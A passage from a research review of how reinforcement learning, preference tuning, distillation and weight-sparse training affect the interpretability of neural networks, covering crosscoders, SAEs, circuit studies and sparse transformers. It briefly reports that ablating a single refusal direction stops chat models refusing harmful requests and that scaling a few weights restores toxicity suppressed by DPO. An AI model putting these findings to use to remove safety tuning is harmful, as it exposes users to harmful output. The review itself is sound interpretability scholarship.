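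Both studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already has, but they differ on whether that is formatting or features that Shi and colleagues call "generalization-controlling."

Shi and colleagues applied their crosscoders to the middle layer, where Du and colleagues found very little change, so the crosscoders could have missed formatting features near the output. Shi's team also started from base models, whereas Du's team started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

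Even so, the two sets of features may have more in common than their names suggest. Shi's team chose features by how much their activity on the newly solved questions rose after reinforcement learning, not by the kind of text that activates them, and kept only those that met this criterion on every test. The tests cover medicine, science and everyday knowledge, but all are multiple choice, so some of the shared features may only help the model pick an option. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what random guessing among five options would give, while the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6%. A model could score this low if it knew many of the answers but couldn't give them in the expected form. Grading the amplified models both strictly and leniently, as Du's team did, would help to show whether the features do more than that.

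A third experiment also suggests a role for format. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. Strengthening one feature raised the rate of correct tool choice by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82, on 40 prompts). The features that best distinguished tool use from ordinary text mostly detected the template of a tool call rather than the general idea of using a tool.

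The number of features needed depends on the crosscoder, so the one-feature result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning built a one-feature circuit. That result came from a crosscoder with a section reserved for each model. An ordinary crosscoder gained 57.5 points with two features and needed 33 features to reach its peak of 70. Passing the activations through a crosscoder with no steering also raised the model's score from 19% to an average of 50%, so the crosscoder itself changed the behaviour it was meant to explain.

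### Base-model SAEs on chat models

If tuning leaves most features in place, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model should still work on the chat version. This mostly holds for Mistral-7B. Replacing a middle layer's activations in the chat model with a base-model SAE's reconstruction raises the prediction loss on web text from 1.70 to 1.80, compared with 1.78 for an SAE trained on the chat model. However, the base-model SAE explains 61% of the variance, while the chat-model SAE explains 69%.

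Those figures exclude the fewer than 1% of activations that are extremely large, many of them at the first token of a text. With these included, the base-model SAE explains only 32% of the variance. Training it on another 5 million tokens raises this to 65%, and takes far fewer tokens than the 800 million needed to train an SAE from scratch.

Both SAEs do worse on the chat model's own answers. Loss on those answers rises from 0.16 to 0.49 with the base-model SAE and to 0.46 with the chat-model SAE. Both SAEs were trained on web text, so the unfamiliar text seems to matter more than which version of the model the SAE came from.

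Transfer also depends on how much tuning changes the weights. It works for a small Qwen 1.5 model but fails for the first Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ by an unusually large amount. Chat models have often gone through both SFT and preference tuning, so comparing the finished model with its base can't separate their effects.

### What preference tuning leaves behind

The experiments with maths and tools reward answers that a program can check. RLHF rewards answers that people like, and developers often use it to suppress unwanted behaviour. RLHF may remove the mechanism behind that behaviour from the network or leave it there unused.

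Lee and colleagues (2024) tuned GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic language using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The weights that promote toxic words barely changed, but the model learned to shift its activations slightly so that inputs that used to trigger those weights no longer did. Scaling up a few weights brought the toxic output back.

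Researchers who had located the toxic weights in the base model could still find them after tuning, which helps interpretability. But tuning also added a mechanism on top of the old one, and someone who studied only the tuned model's normal behaviour might conclude that the old one was gone.

Chat tuning also teaches models to refuse requests, and this behavior can be surprisingly simple to control. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single direction from the activations of each of 13 open chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Minder and colleagues found more structure in Gemma 2 2B, where several refusal features had different triggers. One fired on requests for harmful instructions, and another fired on stereotypes but not on a request to build a bomb.

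About 40% of the features exclusive to Gemma's chat version fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at only these markers closed about as much of the gap between the two models' predictions as adding the most chat-specific half of the selected features. So a good part of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at a few positions, where researchers can look for it.

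### Reading learned feedback from activations

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, asked whether activations also reveal what a model learned from feedback. In one experiment, they rewarded three small models for writing positive text, basing the reward on words that people had rated from −4 to +4. They then passed each tuned model's activations through SAEs and trained a linear probe to estimate how positive or negative a value the model had learned for each word.

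The probes predicted the correct sign for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones, but they barely recovered the ratings themselves. The rank correlation between predicted and true ratings was 0.09 for the best model and 0.02 for the worst. For "precious", which people had rated 2.7, the probe on one model predicted −0.81. Either the model hadn't learned the finer differences or the probe failed to detect them.

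In a second experiment, the team used DPO to make four models either more helpful and harmless or more toxic. Probes then separated the rewarded kind of text from the penalised kind with at least 99.8% accuracy. The labels came from the activations themselves. Each label was the distance from a neutral version of the text, counted as positive for the rewarded version and negative for the penalised one. The probes therefore only had to tell friendly text from hostile text, not recover the feedback itself. A base model may represent that difference just as clearly, so the result can be credited to preference tuning only if the same probe does worse on the untuned model.

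Interventions gave weaker results. When Marks and colleagues removed the SAE features that GPT-4 judged related to the sentiment task, the average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and didn't change in the third. These features therefore accounted for only a small part of what the models had learned.

### Agents trained by reward alone

A language model learns from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so most of its interpretable features may come from next-token prediction. An agent trained from scratch on reward shows what reinforcement learning can produce without pretraining on text.

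*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) examined a reinforcement learning agent, a small convolutional network that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and saws to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward. The third of the network's five convolutional layers contained readable features for coins, saws, enemies and other objects. When the researchers edited the weights by hand to blind the agent to saws, the share of levels it lost to them rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. But the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to saws when the game made them invisible, so the edited agent must have had another way of detecting them that the readable features did not explain.

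The other layers were much harder to read. The game generates a new layout of objects for each level, but it uses only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. The readable features were at exactly the level of abstraction where the game varied. The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, that readable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are diverse enough at that level. A network that sees little variety can memorise shortcuts that needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

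They tested the idea by limiting the number of levels in training. For each number, they trained two agents, and two researchers judged how many of eight features made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 99% |
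| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements behind it were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". They also tried making the game's graphics more varied, but a method that generates a picture to activate a chosen neuron still produced only clouds of colour on this network.

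The reward was the same in every row of the table. The experiment therefore shows that reward alone can produce readable features, and suggests that the variety of the data determines whether it does. It's unclear what the hypothesis predicts for a language model tuned on a narrow set of maths problems, because such a model starts with features learned from far more varied text.

### A small change is not a clearer model

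When reinforcement learning changes little, researchers can keep using the SAEs, probes and feature descriptions they made for the base model. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show how good those tools were. Suppose a neuron in the base model responds to both academic citations and Korean text, and tuning doesn't change it. A crosscoder would give both features a score of 0.5, and the neuron would be as polysemantic as before.

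A large change to a model's internals doesn't necessarily make them harder to interpret. The base model hardly uses many of the features that SFT adds, but each could still have one clear meaning. Minder et al. found that the features exclusive to Gemma's chat version were highly interpretable, including one that fires when the user states something false. A new SAE trained on the chat version might easily capture such a feature, which tools built for the base model would miss.

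Researchers would have to measure the same properties before and after tuning to find out whether it makes a model easier to interpret. No published study appears to have done this for polysemanticity or circuit size across RLHF. The closest evidence on circuits comes from supervised fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box, and found that largely the same circuit did this before and after fine-tuning, but did it better afterward. This suggests that a circuit can survive tuning, but not that it gets smaller.

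A fair test of whether RLHF changes circuit size would need several runs and examples that the model gets right both before and after RLHF. As a control, it would also need a copy of the base model trained on the same answers with supervised fine-tuning at a matched learning rate.

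## Whether distilled models are easier to read than their teachers

A distilled student usually has fewer layers or neurons than its teacher, so researchers have fewer parts to examine. It also has a different training objective, since it learns to match the teacher's probabilities, either alone or along with the labels. Either difference could affect how easy the student is to interpret, and many comparisons change both at once.

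### What a teacher's probabilities add to a label

Suppose a teacher sees a picture of a Border Collie and gives a score, or logit, of 8 to "Border Collie", 4 to "German Shepherd" and 0 to "valley". Distillation usually softens the teacher's probabilities by dividing the logits z by a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

These are the possible training targets for the picture:

| Target | Border Collie | German Shepherd | Valley |
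|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing (10%) | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Teacher, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

For an image of a Border Collie, the label treats "German Shepherd" and "valley" as equally wrong. So does label smoothing, which mixes the label with a uniform distribution to discourage overconfidence. The teacher's probabilities show that a Border Collie looks more like a German Shepherd than like a valley. This difference hardly affects the loss at T = 1, because the wrong classes share less than 2% of the probability, but at T = 4 they share a third of it.

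The student usually minimises a mixture of two terms:

(1 − α) · CE(y, s) + αT² · KL(t′ ‖ s′)

The first term is the cross-entropy between the label y and the student's ordinary probabilities s. The second term compares the teacher's softened probabilities t′ with the student's softened probabilities s′. A high temperature T shrinks the second term's gradients by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² restores them.

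These targets could make a student either harder or easier to interpret. A student that has to reproduce the similarities between classes needs more features than one that only has to pick the right class, and under the capacity argument, a network of fixed width should mix features more when more of them are useful. But the features that many dogs share may be closer to concepts people have words for than the details that separate two breeds.

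### More concept detectors in distilled students

The main evidence that distillation helps comes from Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*. They trained ResNet-18 students on ImageNet with a ResNet-34 teacher and counted concept detectors in the last convolutional layer with Network Dissection, which matches single channels to labelled concepts. The controls were ResNet-18s trained without a teacher, on plain or smoothed labels. Each number is an average over three training runs:

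| Training | Object detectors | Scene detectors | All detectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 146 | 41 | 275 | 69.9% |
| Label smoothing, 10% | 107 | 45 | 219 | 70.1% |
| Label smoothing, 50% | 109 | 81 | 255 | 68.0% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 150 | 43 | 277 | 71.2% |
| Distillation, T = 4 | 155 | 74 | 312 | 70.8% |
| Distillation, T = 16 | 167 | 71 | 343 | 70.9% |
| Self-distillation, T = 4 | 173 | 46 | 316 | 70.6% |

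Han and colleagues attribute the gain to class similarity. A student that learns to give each dog picture some probability of being another breed should learn what dogs have in common, and its detectors should cover whole dogs. The temperature results fit this explanation. At T = 1, where the wrong classes have little weight, distillation produced the most accurate student in the table but almost no extra detectors. Accuracy doesn't explain the gain, since a student trained with α = 0.9 and T = 8 had 318 detectors despite being less accurate than the label-only network (68.9%).

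The types of detector fit the original explanation less well. Distillation at T = 4 added a net 37 detectors, with gains of 33 for scenes and 9 for objects and losses for parts and materials. Label smoothing at 50% produced even more scene detectors, 81, although its uniform targets contain no information about class similarity. So softer targets of any kind may increase the number of scene detectors, while information about class similarity prevents the loss of object detectors that label smoothing causes. Self-distillation, in which the teacher is another ResNet-18, is better evidence for that explanation, because 27 of its 41 additional detectors were for objects.

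The extra detectors may not be cleaner. The study's count of unique detectors rose only from 162 to 166 at T = 4. Han and colleagues define a unique detector as a unit that matches a single concept, and by that definition most of the added detectors match more than one. *Network Dissection* uses the same term for the number of different concepts detected, and by that definition most of the added detectors repeat concepts that the network already detected.

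Distillation also raised the count in four other architectures, from a 19% increase in a ResNet-50 to an almost sevenfold increase in an EfficientNet-B2 (129 to 882). Class similarity alone seems unlikely to explain such a large increase, so the EfficientNet-B2 baseline may have been unusually poor.

A smaller experiment gave mixed results on a different measure. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (Czufarow and Babin, 2026) distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 and used heatmaps to test whether the parts of a picture that influenced the prediction were on the labelled object. Coarse heatmaps improved slightly in some settings, by up to 5.9%. In fine-grained heatmaps, the share of the total that fell on the object dropped by roughly 8% or more in all five settings. When the teacher's probabilities had 90% of the weight, every measure got worse.

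Their students started from pretrained weights and trained for only 15 more epochs, whereas Han and colleagues trained theirs for 100. The experiments also measured different things, and a network can have more channels that match objects while its predictions depend more on pixels outside those objects.

### How DistilGPT2 continues a number sequence

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the circuits of GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers) with those of its student, DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters, 6 layers). The main task was to continue a number sequence hidden in text such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They measured performance by subtracting the logit of the last number given from the logit of the correct next number. The difference averaged 6.11 in GPT-2 and 3.75 in DistilGPT2, so the teacher assigned the correct number roughly 450 times the probability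 of the last number given, and the student about 43 times.

Haskins and Adams worked layer by layer, replacing the activations of each attention head and each MLP (the block of neurons that follows the attention heads in a layer) with averages from scrambled sequences. They kept a component in the circuit if replacing it lowered the logit difference by at least 20%, then tested the connections between components in a similar way. Each circuit alone preserved about 80% of its model's logit difference. Neither model preferred the right answer once its circuit was removed.

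They then worked out what the main heads do from where they attend, and checked this with probes and by restoring single activations. The table gives the loss in performance from removing each head, with layers and heads numbered from zero:

| Function | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Find similar earlier items | Layer 1, head 5: 28% | None found |
| Detect the numbers | Layer 4, head 4: 33% | Layer 2, head 4: 88% |
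| Move them to the last position | Layer 7, head 11: 42% | Layer 3, head 11: 73% |
| Compute the next number | Layer 9, head 1: 35% | Layer 4, head 1: 78% |

The student's circuit was much smaller than the teacher's. It had no counterpart to the first head, or to an MLP in GPT-2 that pushes the model towards repeating the last number. The student also appeared to merge the teacher's MLPs in layers 9 and 10 into its own layer 4 MLP.

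The student's extra reliance on each head looks larger in percentages than it is, because the student's logit difference was smaller to begin with. Removing the number-detecting head lowered the logit difference by 2.0 in the teacher and 3.3 in the student. Removing the head that moves the numbers lowered it by nearly the same amount in both, 2.5 in the teacher and 2.7 in the student.

Haskins and Adams found the same pattern in two other pairs. Removing one component reduced performance by an average of 6.3% in BERT and 16.9% in DistilBERT. The average drop was 0.84% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.2% in Minitron 4B, a student with half as many layers. The BERT comparison is weak evidence because DistilBERT could barely do the task. Its logit difference was 0.49 on one set of examples and −0.17 on a larger one, and percentage changes from a baseline so close to zero mean little.

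The Llama comparison avoids this problem, since the student did slightly better than the teacher. But the student has about half as many components, which would double the average performance drop per component even if the total stayed the same. Removing a single component reduced performance by more than 10% for 0.95% of the teacher's components and 2.27% of the student's, or 10 and 12 components. Two of the teacher's components and eight of the student's caused drops of more than 20%. So the student depended more on its most important components, but the difference was smaller than the averages suggest.

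### Smaller circuits with busier components

A smaller circuit isn't necessarily easier to understand. For example, a teacher might use eight heads for four functions, with one main head and one backup for each. A student that drops the backups and combines two of the functions in one head needs only three heads, but someone who looks at the combined head on a single task could easily miss one of its functions.

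One attention head in DistilBERT detects numbers and also seems to encode which words are next to each other, while the matching head in BERT is more specialised. When this head was removed, BERT lost 7% of its performance and DistilBERT lost all of it.

The merged MLP in DistilGPT2 is a less clear case, because the teacher's two MLPs both help to compute the next number, so combining them may just remove a duplicate. The next-number head also became more specialised in the student. Haskins and Adams looked at the five tokens this head promoted most. In GPT-2, these included the correct number in 87% of cases and the last number given in 59%. In DistilGPT2, they included the correct number in 97% of cases and the last number given in 4%.

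A distilled model that has lost its teacher's backup heads can be easier to study. When researchers remove a head and a backup takes over, the removed head looks unimportant. Removing a head from a model without backups gives clearer results, but the model is also more fragile because no other head compensates for the loss.

### Reasoning models trained on a teacher's text

The best-known distilled language models of recent years learned from text generated by a larger reasoning model rather than from that model's output probabilities. This kind of supervised fine-tuning usually starts from an existing model of the student's size.

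In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) with the Qwen models they started from. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on the middle layer, using equal parts R1 reasoning and general text. Most features were equally strong in the distilled model and its original. The features most specific to the distilled models included one for self-correction, which was often active at the word "wait", and one for checking an answer.

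Baek and Tegmark then removed frequently active features at words such as "wait" and "therefore". This made the students less likely to produce those words but hardly affected the original models. Strengthening one feature made a student check its answer to "What is 5-1?" many times, and strengthening another shortened its reasoning.

The features may be less new, and less related to reasoning, than they look. The crosscoder used the original sparsity penalty, which can make shared features seem exclusive to one model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* found a direction in the base Llama 3.1 8B that makes its distilled version backtrack, so backtracking partly relies on something the base model already had. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that distillation adds specialised attention heads that extend the existing ones rather than replace them. *Where Do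 Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that many apparent reasoning features respond to a few cue words, even when those words are inserted into ordinary text. Baek and Tegmark selected their features at such words.

They also tested whether distillation makes the layout of representations more regular. In a regular layout, the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. The 1.5-billion-parameter student generally fit this pattern less closely than the original model, but the 14-billion-parameter student fit it more closely for every type of word pair tested. This may help interpretability, but the trend is based on only three model sizes, and regular geometry doesn't guarantee that people can understand the features.

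### Adding the teacher's components to the loss

In all these cases, the student can compute its answers in any way that gives the right output. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, added a term to the loss that rewards the student for resembling the teacher inside a known circuit:

L = L(task) + λ Σ (1 − CKA(student head, teacher head))

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two heads on the same batch of inputs. For each head, it computes the similarity between the head's representations of every pair of inputs. It then scores how well the two sets of similarities agree, from 0 to 1. This works even if the heads have different widths.

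Wadhwa and colleagues paired heads by removing each one and matching those whose removal had similar effects on performance. This method is rough, because equally important heads can do different things. In GPT-2's number circuit, for example, removing the head that detects numbers lowered performance almost as much as removing the head that computes the next number (33% and 35%).

The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. One task was to track which object is in which box, and the other was to work out what a character in a story believes. Accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter student, with the whole model and with only the circuit's heads working normally, was:

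| Training | Boxes, whole model | Boxes, circuit only | Beliefs, whole model | Beliefs, circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus matched heads | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The same, plus randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

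On the box task, much of the benefit for interpretability came from restricting which weights could change. The circuit alone reached 91% of the whole model's accuracy when all weights were trained, and 97% when only the circuit's heads were trained. Adding the alignment term raised accuracy but kept this share about the same, at 96%. On the belief task, adding the term raised the share from 92% to 100%.

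Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether the mechanism itself had transferred to a 1-billion-parameter student on the box task. They scored each head's contribution to the answer and compared the scores of matched heads in student and teacher. The rank correlation was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers alone and 0.55 with alignment. The aligned heads attended more to the correct object. So a training objective can make a student's circuit more like one that researchers already understand.

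The method only works when someone has found the teacher's circuit and the student already has a weak version of the ability. It also gives no reason to expect neurons that are easier to interpret, because centered kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't change when a head's activations are rotated.

### Separating the teacher's effect from the student's size

To show that distillation changes interpretability, researchers need to compare the student with a model of the same size trained without a teacher. In Han and colleagues' results for larger networks, a ResNet-50 trained on labels had 1,008 concept detectors, while a ResNet-34 distilled from a ResNet-50 had 329. A ResNet-34 trained on labels had only 267, so the smaller architecture accounts for the whole drop, and distillation added 62 detectors.

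Whether the student is easier to read than its teacher also depends on whether one compares the number of concept detectors or their share of channels. Detectors make up 49% of the last layer's channels in the teacher, 52% in the label-trained ResNet-34 and 64% in the student. But the teacher has about three times as many detectors as the student, because the last layer has 2,048 channels in a ResNet-50 and only 512 in a ResNet-34.

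Several other studies have a same-size control:

- Czufarow and Babin compared their students with an undistilled ResNet-34, although the students' extra 15 epochs of training could account for some of the difference.
- *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compared the features used by 20 students, 20 teachers and 20 independently trained baseline models. The teachers used fewer features per example than the baselines.
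- *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) measured interactions, which are joint effects of several input words on the output. Distilled students had fewer strong interactions than the same models after ordinary fine-tuning, and shared more of them with the teacher. Fewer interactions make the output easier to explain in terms of the input, but this doesn't show that the neurons are clearer.
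- Wadhwa and colleagues trained students of the same size with different losses, including one without the alignment term.

Haskins and Adams did not compare DistilGPT2 with a six-layer model trained only on next-token prediction, which might rely on its main heads just as heavily. Baek and Tegmark compared their distilled models with models of the same size that had no further training, so training on long solutions from any source could have produced the new features. Kim and colleagues addressed part of this problem by training the same small students on the same problems while gradually changing the teacher from one that reasons at length to one that answers briefly. The directions in which training moved the weights changed most when the teacher stopped reasoning at length, but its solutions also shortened most at that point, so either could be the cause.

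DistilGPT2 raises a further problem because its developers started it with the weights of every other GPT-2 layer, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) note in *What Survives Distillation?*. All three heads that Haskins and Adams matched in the number circuit have the same head number within their layer in both models (4, 11 and 1). Head numbers are arbitrary, so with 12 heads per layer, all three would match by chance about once in 1,700 cases. The student probably inherited these heads with its starting weights instead of learning them from the teacher's outputs. A good control would therefore start from the same copied layers and train on the same text, but without the teacher's probabilities.

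### Why an explanation of the teacher may fail for the student

A student trained to match its teacher's outputs can still compute them differently. Linear identifiability doesn't rule this out, because it requires the two models' probabilities to match exactly, and real students match their teachers' only approximately. It also covers only the last layer's representations, and much of a circuit usually lies in earlier layers.

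Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that one of GPT-2's circuits survived in DistilGPT2 and another didn't. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 put 86% of its probability on later years and DistilGPT2 put 75%. DistilGPT2 used a head in layer 4 whose attention closely matched that of GPT-2's head in layer 9. The same two heads also compute the next number in a sequence. But on the Alice-and-Bob task, GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT2 did so in only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. GPT-2 has heads that copy the right name, and no head in DistilGPT2 had taken over that work. DistilGPT2 still writes fluent text, so someone could easily assume that the circuit was intact.

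Tools built for the teacher also transfer poorly to the student. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied GPT-2's SAE for layer 5 to the same layer of DistilGPT2, the reconstruction error was 35 times as large as on GPT-2. Comparing layers at the same relative depth worked better, but in the middle and late layers a feature's activations in the two models still correlated at only about 0.53.

Even a close match between components doesn't show that an explanation of the teacher applies to the student. Haskins and Adams proposed a score for how well a student's components match the teacher's in activations and importance, with a maximum of 1. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.92 on the Alice-and-Bob task, which DistilGPT2 can't do. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which aren't teacher and student, scored 0.77 on number sequences. The last MLPs of BERT and DistilBERT had very similar activations on the number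 task (cosine similarity 0.93), but removing the MLP reduced BERT's performance by 77% and DistilBERT's by only 5%. Researchers who want to reuse an explanation of the teacher therefore have to repeat the interventions on the student, even where the two models' activations are similar.

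## Training with sparsity built in

Distillation losses, cross-entropy and reward usually depend only on a model's outputs, so any effect on the interpretability of its internals is a by-product. Developers can also train for interpretability directly. They have done this on a small scale by requiring non-negative outputs in contrastive learning and by matching heads in circuit distillation.

Training can encourage sparsity through a penalty or a constraint. With a penalty, training minimises L + λR, where L is the usual loss and R measures how complex the network is. With a constraint, training minimises L alone, but only among networks that meet a condition, such as having at most k nonzero weights. Penalties are easier to train with, but training can often lower them without making the network any simpler. Suppose R is the sum of the activations in a ReLU layer. Halving the layer's incoming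 weights and biases and doubling its outgoing weights halves R, but the network still computes the same function with just as many active neurons. This rescaling can't get around a limit on nonzero weights, because it doesn't change how many there are.

Researchers usually use sparsity as a measurable stand-in for readability. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on a given input, and weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. A network can have the first without the second, since a neuron that rarely fires may still take input from every channel in the layer below. Leo Gao of OpenAI points out in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity guarantees few interactions between features, as long as one treats the network's own neurons and channels as the features.

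### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code with the ordinary next-token loss. After each update, they kept only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. With a limit of two nonzero weights, for example, (0.9, −0.4, 0.3, 0.05) becomes (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0). Training still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a later update can make one large enough to be kept.

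The limit tightens gradually, starting with all the weights and usually reaching its target halfway through training, when about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Activations are also mildly sparse, with about a quarter nonzero. One table stays dense. It adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

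To look for circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they gave every node in the model an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single read from or write to a residual-stream channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. They then trained the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on, and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

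These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come directly from how Gao and colleagues measure circuit size. They mainly count edges, the nonzero weights between a circuit's nodes. If 20 neurons read from 20 channels, a dense model has 400 edges between them, even if most of those edges matter little. A model in which 1 weight in 16 is nonzero would have about 25 edges between the same number of nodes. Counting nodes as well would help show how much of the gain comes from using fewer nodes.

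At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss. Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

### How a sparse model closes a string

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that matches the closing mark to the opening one almost perfectly.

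The first MLP layer contributes two neurons. One is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, so it detects where a string starts. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records which kind it is.

A later attention head uses both signals. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions that match best. This head takes its key from the detector and its value from the type neuron. The query at the final token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value favours a closing double mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

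The two neurons and the key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found this circuit by following the weights, without knowing the task. But some of the nodes also respond to other things outside the task.

### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

In another task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and predicts a double bracket if the average is high enough. This method can fail on longer text because the average shrinks as tokens are added. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10.

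The researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists and confirmed this on the complete model, which is strong evidence that the circuit describes what the model does. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also made the model predict a double bracket. The long-list failure also occurred in dense models of similar ability.

The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team removed or merged some redundant parts by hand. Each of the three circuits the team studied closely took a researcher about a day. On more complex tasks, sparse models still spread concepts over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than dense models do.

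### The price of zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense model. Graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers efficiently but gain little from zeros scattered through them. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Better software and training could reduce the compute needed, but the team doubts that sparse models will ever match dense ones in efficiency or reach frontier capability.

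They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 Small has. They hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for circuit patterns that also occur in frontier models. In his post on kinds of sparsity, Leo Gao describes having to pretrain a special model as a downside of the approach, accepted because the resulting circuits are so clean.

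### Bridges to an existing model

To learn about an existing dense model, the team trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges, one before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back.

Training rewards accurate translation between the two models. It also runs hybrids, in which one model processes the text up to some layer and the other processes the remaining layers, and penalises any difference between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. The sparse model therefore has to compute something similar to the dense model between one bridge and the next.

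Researchers can then change a channel they understand in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. In one test, they changed the quotation-type channel as if a single quotation mark, not a double one, had opened the string. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

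These are only two hand-picked examples. They show that the bridge can carry a useful direction between the models, but the models can still compute that information differently between bridges. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest bridging only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, to save compute.

### Circuits that pruning invents

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories, counting nodes rather than edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, recognising questions, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So the advantage isn't just a result of counting edges.

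Drori then tested whether the circuits existed before pruning. In one task, the model reads a sentence about a named person and continues it with "he" or "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, which makes no sense in English. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. Pruning can evidently create a mechanism that the model never used for that purpose, by removing selected parts of the model.

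Pruning can also change what the remaining parts do. After pruning, an attention head in one circuit that normally attends back to the name attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels responded almost only to names. In another circuit, a node that was positive for male names in the full model became negative for female names.

A third test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two names in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

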